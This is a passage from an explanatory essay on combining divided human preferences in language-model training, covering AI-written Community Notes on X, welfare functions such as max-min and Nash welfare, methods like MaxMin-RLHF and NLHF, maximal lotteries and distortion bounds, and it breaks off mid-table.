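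In R Street's figures, 71.5% of the AI-written notes, or about 22,500, were still waiting for a decision, and R Street classified 7,040 of these as lacking enough ratings. If the filter accounts for the rest, it stopped about 15,500 notes, almost half of all the notes the AI accounts wrote. Some of those may have been misleading or partisan, but others were probably accurate corrections that one side didn't want to see.

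Better writing can get more notes shown on divisive subjects. X showed 15.8% of AI-written notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones. For war and conflict, the shares were 13.2% and 7.1%. The AI writers may have picked easier posts, but the results suggest that some human notes failed because of how they were written, not because agreement was impossible. X still showed a smaller share of AI notes on these two subjects than on average.

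X shows a note only if it scores at least 0.40, but a chatbot usually has to give some answer. Training with a reward only makes higher-scoring responses more common, even if the highest score is low. In the running example, M scores below X's threshold, yet the trained policy produces it 86% of the time. Users couldn't tell that one of the two sides found the answer only somewhat helpful.

A developer could treat declining to answer as a response with a fixed reward. If that reward is 0.40 and the starting model is equally likely to decline, write P, write M or write Q, the trained policy with β at 0.1 declines 79% of the time and writes M 18% of the time. The size of the fixed reward then determines how much disagreement there must be before the model usually declines. If it is high, people get no help with the questions that divide them.

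Li and Bakker's AI writer declined to write notes for 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because it predicted that people were unlikely to find them misleading. It still wrote too often. Raters who found fault with a note said it wasn't needed 36.6% of the time for AI notes and 25.7% of the time for human ones, often because the writer had corrected a joke or an opinion. R Street found the same weakness across AI accounts, so in practice these writers have had more trouble with writing unneeded notes than with being too cautious.

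Choosing principles by a bridging score leaves disputes unaddressed at an earlier stage, in the constitution rather than in the model's responses. In Collective Constitutional AI, statements that divided the two clusters scored poorly and were left out of the constitution, so it gave no direct guidance on those disputes. The model still had to respond when users raised them. Huang and colleagues observed that it tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing. Some users will find this constructive and others evasive. The Polis votes can't settle that disagreement because participants voted on principles and never saw the responses.

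### When the model changes what raters see

A bridging score depends on a record of past disagreement, which a successful model changes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. R Street had put the share from all AI accounts at 13.9% for the seven months to March.

Community Notes estimates raters' positions from how they rate. It can infer a lot from a rating of a divisive note, but nothing from a rating of a note that everyone likes. Suppose one person rates ten equally divisive notes and another rates one such note and nine that divide nobody. If their ratings are equally noisy, the margin of error on the second person's estimated position is about 3.2 (√10) times as large. If a model became very good at avoiding division, the formula would gradually lose the information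 it needs to recognise division. One-sided approval could then pass for agreement, because the formula could no longer identify which raters were on which side.

This is a prediction, and none of the field studies measured whether the estimates of raters' positions had become less reliable. Divisive notes are still common on X, as we can see from the number its filter holds back. The danger would be greater in a system where a single trained model wrote nearly everything.

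The pool of raters can change too. De and colleagues found that people who rated collaborative notes were more politically polarised than those who rated other notes, and had submitted more ratings (an average of 936 against 252). Some raters disliked AI-written notes altogether, and said so in 4.8% of suggestions. A reward model fitted to ratings of human notes would be predicting a different group's opinions of a different kind of text, so its predictions would need regular checks against new ratings.

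Human writers are another safeguard, since they add notes that the model wouldn't write. Li and colleagues worry that these volunteers will lose interest if AI notes dominate. R Street saw no sign of this up to March 2026, when volunteers were still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. Because AI accounts have since taken a much larger share of visible notes, volunteers may now have less reason to continue.

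Li and colleagues propose two ways to limit these effects. X could record whether a person or a model wrote each note and adjust the formula if the two kinds get different ratings. It could also group near-identical notes before showing them to raters, so that people don't rate five versions of one argument when they could be rating other notes.

They insist that only humans should rate notes. R Street instead recommends adding AI raters, trained on past human ratings from across the political spectrum, because volunteers can't keep up with the number of notes. It would label these ratings and give them less weight. AI raters could safely help decide which notes volunteers see first. But if their ratings counted towards the bridging score, notes written by a model trained with RLCF could be judged by AI raters that learned from the same data as the reward model and share its mistakes. A note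 that exploited one of those mistakes would score well both in training and on the platform.

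## Averages, worst-off groups and products of utilities as rewards

If a bridging reward averages approval from two sides, a gain on one side can cancel a loss on the other. Using the lower of the two approvals prevents this. Choosing a welfare function involves the same decision, with utilities in place of approvals, because the function determines how much one community must gain to make up for another's loss.

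### The power-mean family

Economists often use the power mean. If community g makes up a share w_g of the population and gets utility u_g from a response, the response's welfare is

W = (Σ w_g · u_gᵖ)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

This is the p-mean from the bridging literature, with utilities in place of approval rates. It gives the population's average utility at p = 1, a weighted product of utilities as p approaches 0, and the utility of the worst-off community, however small, as p falls towards minus infinity. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining.

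| Response | Utility to A (56%) | Utility to B (30%) | Utility to C (14%) | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.370 | 0 | 0 |

P has the highest average, while M, the only response that gives every community something, has the highest product and the highest minimum. M overtakes P once p falls below about 0.86, so in this example giving even slightly more weight to the worse-off changes the winner.

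The minimum of the groups' approval rates is the Remesh score, and the product of those rates is the Polis score. With utilities instead of approval rates, M's minimum no longer depends on where people set their threshold for approval, but the developer needs to know that A's 0.4 is really lower than B's 0.5.

An average over communities also differs from an average over people. If each community counts equally, M averages 0.63 and P averages 0.33. Some of the training methods described below use this kind of average.

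### Axioms that single out each function

For positive utilities, a standard result in welfare economics derives the power means from unanimity, anonymity, continuity, separability and scale invariance. Separability means that a community equally well off under two responses does not affect how they are ranked. Scale invariance means that multiplying everybody's utilities by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The Pigou–Dalton principle then rules out values of p above 1, because it requires that moving a little utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers welfare.

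Choosing one member of the family requires a stronger assumption. The average follows from anonymity, unanimity and the condition that adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change the ranking of options. Only gains and losses then matter, and everyone's count equally, so options must be ranked by total utility, which gives the same ranking as the average.

John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion in 1955 from assumptions about risk. Under his theorem, which Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on, a society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences over uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility and it is indifferent whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also implies that tossing a coin between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss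 can be fairer because it gives each side a chance.

The product of utilities follows if multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of responses. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the argument for the average applies to the logarithms. The sum of the logarithms ranks responses in the same order as the product.

Peter Hammond's equity axiom supports maximizing the minimum utility. It applies when two people disagree about which of two responses is better, one of them is worse off than the other under both, and nobody else is affected. The axiom ranks the responses as the worse-off person does, however little she gains and however much the other loses. Together with anonymity and a strong form of unanimity, it yields leximin, which compares the worst-off first and moves to the next worst-off to break ties. P and Q tie on the minimum.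 If each community counts once, leximin ranks Q higher because it leaves only one community with nothing. If each person counts, it ranks P higher because 44% of people are left with nothing instead of 56%.

### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, is the starting point for most work on training with the minimum. It replaces the single reward model with one for each group:

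1. Sort the annotators into groups. If nobody knows the groups in advance, an algorithm fits several reward models, moves each annotator to the model that best predicts her choices, refits the models, and repeats.
2. Fit each group's reward r_g to that group's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Train the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, minus the usual KL penalty:

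min over g of E[ r_g(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

During training, the algorithm checks which group currently has the lowest average reward and updates the policy with that group's reward model.

In the larger experiment, the policy was Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators using prompts that described their preferences. The training data mixed 60 simulated users split evenly between two groups, which is the easiest case for a method meant to protect minorities.

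The formula takes the minimum of the communities' average rewards under the policy, not of their rewards for a single response, so a policy can raise the minimum by varying its responses. The table shows the best policies for the running example with the true utilities and no KL penalty. The second row maximises the average while giving every community at least 0.2.

| What the policy maximises | P | M | Q | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C | Average |
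|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.560 |
| Average, with a floor of 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.542 |
| Product | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.526 |
| Minimum | 35% | 32% | 32% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.484 |

The max-min policy uses all three responses about equally often and gives every community 0.48, whereas always writing M would give A 0.4. Training toward this policy applies the idea of Diamond's coin toss, which is fair on average, but a member of B may still receive P on any one occasion.

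*MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as a generalisation of training on a weighted sum of rewards. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, so max-min training looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. In the example, those weights are 48% for A, 45% for B and 6% for C. The method therefore still weights the communities, but the weights depend on how their preferences conflict instead of on population shares. C gets a small weight because it is easy to satisfy.

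### Minorities with little data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) argue in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min training fails the groups most in need of protection because their reward models are fitted to too little data. In their analysis of linear rewards, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of its number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is roughly ten times as large as the bound for a reward fitted to all of them. Max-min training then optimizes a poor estimate of what the minority wants and may misidentify the worst-off group.

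In a repeat of a small experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF* on film reviews, the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority needed to be about 20% of the population before its scores came near the majority's.

Their remedy assumes that groups share some values. Each group's reward weights θ_g are a mixture of K traits common to everyone:

θ_g = B · m_g

The matrix B represents the traits and is learned from all the data. The vector m_g contains the weight group g gives each trait, so a minority's few comparisons are needed only to estimate a small number of weights. The policy is still trained to maximise the minimum reward across groups.

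The table compares this method with separate reward models. In the review task, which used GPT-2, the majority now wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. In the maths task, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to step-by-step Socratic explanation.

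| Task and minority share | Minority score, separate | Minority score, shared | Majority score, separate | Majority score, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Maths, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Maths, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Maths, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
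| Maths, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

Sharing traits helps small minorities in both tasks, and usually the majority too. In maths, separate models serve the minority better once it reaches 15% of the population, as expected if sharing traits compensates for missing data. Other results fit this explanation less well. With separate models, the maths minority scored 0.239 at 1% of the population but only 0.137 at 5%, although it had five times as much data. Variation between training runs may account for some of these differences.

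The effect on the majority also depends on the measure. At a 10% minority share in the review task, the majority's average score rose from 0.592 to 0.767, but the share of responses that the majority would prefer to those of a policy trained on the true rewards fell from 40% to 32%.

A third task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The majority was the worse-off group, because it cared mostly about harmlessness while the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, sharing traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This is a loss by the max-min standard, since the lowest group score fell, though Mukherjee and colleagues present it as a gain for the minority.

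### Weights that follow each group's record

Max-min training learns from one group at a time and discards what the others' rewards reveal. In *APPA* (2026), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki keep every group in the update but give more weight to those that the model has served badly. Each group holds its own preference data and sends back only scores for the model's responses. The algorithm keeps a running record h_g of each group's past scores and sets its weight to

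α_g ∝ exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1)

The reward for a response is log((1/N) · Σ exp(α_g · r_g)), where N is the number of groups, α_g is group g's weight and r_g is its score for the response. A group whose record is 0.05 lower than another's gets 1.65 times the other's weight. When the typical spread of the groups' scores is below about 10% of their mean, training switches to a plain average.

The formula adapts a welfare family from Park and colleagues (2024), (1/α) · log((1/N) · Σ exp(α · r_g)), which moves from the minimum group reward to the maximum as α rises. Adding a constant to everyone's reward raises welfare by that constant, so the family can handle negative rewards, unlike the product of utilities. Srewa and colleagues list the Pigou–Dalton principle among its properties, but this holds only when α is zero or negative. Their own weights are positive, so the exponential slightly favours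 whichever group already scores higher, and the protection for badly served groups comes from the differences between the weights.

They tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on opinion surveys. The models had to either predict what share of each group would choose each answer or rank the answers by popularity. In the table, GlobalQA compares countries and OpinionQA compares demographic groups in the United States. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

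| Task and model | Worst group: average | Worst group: minimum | Worst group: adaptive | Mean: average | Mean: minimum | Mean: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.861 |
| GlobalQA shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| GlobalQA shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.824 |
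| GlobalQA order, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.511 |
| OpinionQA order, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.499 |
| OpinionQA order, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.424 | 0.428 | 0.450 |

Training on the minimum didn't reliably raise the minimum. In the first two rows, it left the worst-off country no better off than training on the average did. Adaptive weights did best for the worst group in the first four rows, including the case where Srewa and colleagues highlight a 28% improvement over training on the average. In that case, Gemma's worst group scored 0.434 before training, so training on either the average or the minimum lowered its score.

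These results don't show how much a majority loses when small groups are protected, because every country or demographic group counts once, whatever its size. Even the "average" in this experiment therefore has no built-in bias towards populous groups. The target is also narrow, since a model can predict a country's survey answers accurately without writing responses that people there would want. The targets also came from another model that filled gaps in the surveys.

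### Floors under each person's welfare

A developer can also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose formula for who gains from a deployed model appeared earlier, show that this is a tractable problem when utilities are linear in a response's features. Each person's benefit is then her own weights multiplied by an "impact" vector, which summarises how the model's choices change the features that people receive:

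Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

The set of achievable impacts is convex, so maximising average welfare subject to a floor Uₙ ≥ bₙ for each person n is a linear programme. Its solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which person n's weight is wₙ + ηₙ instead of wₙ. The added weight ηₙ is above zero only for people whose utility is exactly at their floor.

In the running example, raising the floor from 0 to 0.2 changes the policy from P alone to 60% P and 40% M, and lowers the average by only 0.018. B is the only community exactly at the floor, and increasing its weight from 0.30 to 0.392 makes P and M equally good. The highest floor that every community can reach is 0.48, which gives the max-min policy and lowers the average by 0.076. A developer can therefore use the floor to choose policies between maximizing the average and maximizing the minimum, and can see how much each increase in the floor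 lowers the average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to people's choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems, and chatbot responses. For chatbot responses, they used the Community Alignment dataset and kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses. Both ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare left some of these annotators worse off than choosing between responses at random. Floors removed those losses, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people with unusual preferences.

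The researchers calculated these effects from fitted utilities and didn't train a language model. A guarantee that someone stays above her floor is only as reliable as those utilities, which predicted 87.8% of held-out choices about kidneys, 74.5% about chatbot responses and 60.1% about trolley problems, compared with 50% for guessing. The guarantee therefore means little for trolley problems.

### Systems that write consensus statements

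Systems that write one statement for a whole group have made the most direct use of welfare functions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked people to write opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted possible consensus statements. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined these predictions to rank the drafts. The researchers considered several welfare functions, including the average and the minimum.

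Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of a prompted language model more than 70% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on whose views were included. The researchers used the welfare function to choose among drafts, not as the reward for training the model that wrote them, which limits how far the model could exploit errors in the predictions.

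The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), builds on that system but replaces the welfare function with an election. Its reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and Schulze's voting rule picks the winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system writes new drafts. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Because the election uses only rankings, it doesn't need to compare how strongly people prefer one draft to another, but it also can't protect someone with a lot to lose.

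Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that these systems address fairness only after a language model has chosen the drafts. They instead apply the welfare function as the model writes the text. For each participant, they prompt a language model with her opinion and treat the probability it gives each next word or phrase as a measure of her approval. Multiplying the probabilities along a statement gives her utility for it. In their toy example, one person favours solar power and the other nuclear. "We should invest in clean energy" gets 0.7 from both, and continuing "with a diverse portfolio" gets 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole statement has a utility of 0.56 for one and 0.63 for the other. "Go nuclear" has a utility of 0.2 for the solar supporter and 0.6 for the nuclear supporter.

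If the system may choose at random, Blair and Larson maximise the product of the participants' expected utilities. The resulting lottery lies in the "core", meaning that no coalition would do better by leaving with its share of the probability. Formally, there is no coalition S of the n participants and no other lottery q for which

(|S| / n) · Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S

with at least one member strictly better off than under the chosen lottery p.

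In the running example, always writing M fails this test. Community A could take its 56% share of the probability, put it all on P, and get 0.56 instead of 0.4. Always writing P fails too, because B and C get nothing from it. The lottery that maximises the product, with 27% P and 73% M, gives A exactly 0.56, and no coalition can improve on it. On an artificial set of 81 statements, Blair and Larson confirmed that coalitions couldn't beat the product-maximising lottery, while the statement with the highest total utility became easy to beat as opinions polarised.

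The guarantee covers only statements that the algorithm considers. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with length, so for longer texts the algorithm has to restrict the choice at each step. Blair and Larson prove that this restriction can reduce the product of utilities to an arbitrarily small fraction of what is achievable.

When a group needs a single statement, the researchers search for the one that maximises the lowest utility in the group. On three topics from the Habermas Machine's data, they measured how unlikely each statement was under a language model prompted with the least satisfied person's opinion, where lower scores are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four drafts, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine, and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements. The comparison favours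 their method because it used the same measure to guide its search. The original statements also came from a different language model, and no participants rated the new ones. In a separate test on 42 people's views about abortion, the model's probabilities correlated with people's ratings, but the correlation was fairly low even when the model was given their full opinions.

### Comparing utilities between people

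The axioms show what each welfare function requires of people's utility scales. The average requires a common unit, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same for everyone. The minimum requires comparable levels, to identify who is worst off. The product requires neither, but each person's scale must have a meaningful zero. The table shows what happens in the running example when the utility numbers change but every community's ranking stays the same.

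| Change to the utilities | Average picks | Minimum picks | Product picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | M | M |
| Double all of B's | Q | M | M |
| Add 0.5 to all of B's and C's | P | P | P |
| Add 2 to everyone's | P | M | P |

These choices are easy to miss with learned rewards, which look like utilities on a common scale. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so the data cannot distinguish the first row from the third, yet the minimum picks M in one and P in the other. In max-min training, the group that counts as worst off can therefore depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model.

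Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy is the most random. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward, even though it leaves that group's ideal policy unchanged. The result can therefore hold only if something else has already fixed the zero point of each group's rewards.

The unit is also misleading, because a large reward gap can come from agreement within a group as well as from strong feelings. Suppose a close-knit community makes up 20% of the population and 95% of its members prefer P to M. The rest of the population is more varied, and 65% of it prefers M. The two groups' reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.62 respectively, so the weighted average favours P by 0.59 to 0.50, although 53% of the whole population prefers M. If the developer centres each group's rewards on zero, the minimum also picks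 P. Both rules therefore favour the community, although the data contain no evidence that it has more at stake.

Most experiments in this field avoid the difficulty by design. Mukherjee and colleagues built each group's true score from measures such as brevity and tone, and in two of their three tasks put them on a scale from 0 to 1. Srewa and colleagues used similarity to survey answers, which has the same scale for every group but doesn't measure how much a good match matters to anyone. A developer with real annotators doesn't start with a shared scale.

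Measuring each person against her own baseline reduces the problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's utility to zero for a random choice between the two responses, so a floor of zero only requires knowing whether she is better off than with that random choice. They also consider limiting each person's loss to a fraction of the most she could gain. Neither floor requires comparing one person with another, but the average they maximise subject to these floors still does. The core also requires comparing each person's utility only with her own.

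Choosing the baseline is then a large part of the moral decision. If the developer uses the existing model as the baseline, and that model already writes P, community A has nothing to gain from any other response. A floor at the existing level would keep P in place, however little the other communities get from it.

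## Randomised and proportional training targets

A policy is a probability distribution over responses, so a developer can train it towards a lottery as well as towards a single winner. An election decided by lottery draws once for everyone, but a language model draws again each time someone asks, so a response with a probability of 30% reaches about 30% of the people who ask. The max-min and product policies in the running example were lotteries of this kind. Calculating them required utilities, but other lotteries can be calculated from comparisons alone.

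### Maximal lotteries

Lotteries are most useful when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 20% of people rank three responses a > b > c, 40% rank them b > c > a, and 40% rank them c > a > b. The margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other.

| Pair | Who prefers the first response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 0.2 |
| b over c | 60% | 0.2 |
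| c over a | 80% | 0.6 |

Whichever response a developer picks, a majority would rather have another one. To compare two lotteries instead, draw a response from each and average the margin between them over many draws. A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery q beats it:

Σ p(y) · q(z) · m(y, z) ≥ 0 for every q

where m(y, z) is the margin of y over z and the sum runs over all pairs. It is enough to check p against each single response. In the example, that gives three conditions:

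- Against a: 0.6 · p(c) ≥ 0.2 · p(b)
- Against b: 0.2 · p(a) ≥ 0.2 · p(c)
- Against c: 0.2 · p(b) ≥ 0.6 · p(a)

So p(b) is at least three times p(a), p(a) is at least p(c), and p(c) is at least a third of p(b). All three can be true only if each pair is exactly equal to its limit, so the maximal lottery is 20% a, 60% b and 20% c.

The lottery gives b the highest probability because b loses only to a, and c beats a so heavily that the lottery rarely picks a. The Borda count would instead pick c, which wins 60% of the vote on average, and as many people rank c first as rank b first.

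Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed the theory. At least one exists for every set of margins. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. Removing a response that the lottery never selects leaves the lottery maximal, and adding exact copies of a response only splits that response's probability between them. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the outcome is not a ranking. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

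Another drawback of the rule is that a response can become less likely when some people rank it higher. Suppose that a quarter of the people who rank b, c, a had at first ranked b, a, c. The margin of c over a would then have been 0.4, and the lottery 25% a, 50% b and 25% c. When those people move c above a, c's probability falls from 25% to 20%. This is because response a becomes a less attractive choice, which helps b, the response that a beats.

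Halpern and colleagues add that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close it is to the original. If 50.1% of people prefer P to M and 49.9% prefer M to P, the lottery always gives P. If someone then added a slightly better wording of M that 50.1% of people preferred to each of the others, the lottery would always give that wording instead.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can list every response that a language model might write, so a developer can't solve for the maximal lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches it by training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, which a single score per response can't. The target is the policy with the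 best worst-case record against any rival:

max over π of min over π′ of Pr(a response from π beats a response from π′)

This is a game between two players with the same options and opposite interests. Its Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats on average, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

In practice, training uses self-play, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the winners more likely. The reward for a response is therefore its Borda score against the policy's current output, whereas standard training scores it against a fixed set of candidates.

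That difference changes the winner in the running example. If the policy starts by writing P, M and Q equally often, M has a tiny lead. Training makes Q rarer, and P moves ahead once Q falls below 30% of the output. P then keeps gaining until the policy writes nothing else.

When preferences form a cycle, a policy trained only to beat its latest version can move from a to c to b and back to a. Averaging over past versions helps, and so does the usual KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues report that the penalised game always has exactly one equilibrium. In the running example, if the starting model writes P, M and Q equally often and β is 0.1, that equilibrium is 50% P, 36% M and 13% Q. At β = 0.01, P gets 99.5%.

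*Jackpot!* tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers invented populations with preferences over colours, drew 2,048 comparisons from each, and asked the model for its favourite colour. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues.

| Preferences | Standard training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
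| Three people rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| A cycle of three equal groups | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first case is the earlier example in which red wins the Borda count although a majority ranks blue first. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, reverses the result of standard training but not of self-play. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so the choice of green came from noise in training.

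These results confirm that the algorithms behave as the theory predicts when the only possible responses are three one-word answers. They don't show that self-play finds the equilibrium over the enormous number of possible essays, or that a preference model fitted to real annotators would be accurate enough to guide it. The theory also assumes that indifferent people choose at random, so if annotators tend to pick whichever response appears first, the developer has to randomise the order.

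### How much average utility a rule can lose

A lottery that no majority would replace can still be bad for people on average, because majority votes don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Distortion measures this loss as the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy a method produces. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve.

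If people always choose the response they prefer, the distortion of the Borda count is infinite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assumed instead that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when they care more. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

The number η describes how consistently people choose. Gölz and colleagues write it as β and call it a temperature, although a higher value means less randomness. A developer can't adjust η and has to estimate it from how people behave. Gölz and colleagues suggest asking how often someone would mistakenly pick their least favourite response over their favourite. If the answer is 1% of the time, η is log(99/1), or about 4.6.

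They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

even with unlimited comparisons. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. The Borda count, and therefore standard training without a KL penalty, does worse. Its distortion is at most D², and for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the best possible.

| Chance of choosing the favourite over the least favourite | η | D, achieved by maximal lotteries | D², the upper bound for the Borda count |
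|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More careful annotators make the guarantee worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

The proof that no method can do better uses a population in which every comparison splits 50–50 and so provides no information. A small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and the others 0.01. At η = 4.6, a minority of 2.3% is enough to produce the even split, because its members almost always choose the special response while the majority only slightly favours the alternative. The special response has an average utility of 0.023 and the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34. Since no method can tell which response is special, the average utility it achieves can barely exceed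 0.0098 when there are many responses.

The guarantee for maximal lotteries takes only a few steps. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η · (u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓ · v), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Let U be the average utility of the maximal lottery and U* the highest average utility that any policy achieves. Averaging the inequality over people and responses shows that the lottery's win rate against the best policy, minus one half, is at most η · (U/4 − ℓ · U*). A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every policy, so this upper bound can't be negative. Therefore U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. The Borda winner's win rate is guaranteed only against randomly drawn responses, so the argument has to compare it with a random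 response first, and the factor D enters twice.

The same guarantee holds for NLHF with a KL limit, whatever the starting model, provided the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. Standard training lacks this guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η. In the construction of Gölz and colleagues, annotators nearly always compare each of two responses with a popular third one, which the starting model hardly ever writes. These comparisons provide little information about how the first two rank against each other, yet the KL limit restricts the policy to those two, so training can favour the much worse one. The example depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model, and it is an open question whether standard training can fail this badly without one.

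All these bounds assume that η is the same for everyone, and this assumption determines how much each person counts. At η = 4.6, an attentive person who values P over M by 0.5 picks M 9% of the time. A careless person with the same preference might pick M 25% of the time, so her choices would look like those of an attentive person who values P over M by only 0.24. Under the guarantee, careless people therefore count as if their preferences were weaker. The guarantee also covers only average utility, and Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a divided population.

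### Shares in proportion to support

Neither a maximal lottery nor low distortion guarantees anything to a minority. A maximal lottery randomises only when majorities conflict with each other. In the running example, P is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always gives P, which is the worst response for the 44% of people in communities B and C.

The simplest rule that does give minorities a share is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows her first choice. It would give P 56% of the time, Q 30% and M 14%. Despite its name, it satisfies anonymity, and nobody can gain by lying about her favourite. The difficulty, as with plurality, is that pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each response first. The percentages in the running example would be exactly the same in this population:

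| Ranking | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| P, M, Q | 26% |
| M, P, Q | 30% |
| M, Q, P | 14% |
| Q, P, M | 30% |

Here M is the favourite of 44% of people instead of 14%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore work with upper bounds. If 56% of people prefer P to M, at most 44% can rank M first. In general, the share who rank y first is at most

u(y) = the lowest share of the vote that y gets against any other response

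and their policy writes each response in proportion to this bound:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z)

The bounds in the running example are 0.56 for P, 0.44 for M and 0.30 for Q, which add up to 1.30. Dividing by that total gives 43% P, 34% M and 23% Q. In the earlier cycle, the bounds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the policy matches the first-choice shares exactly.

| Target in the running example | P | M | Q | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C | Average |
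|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
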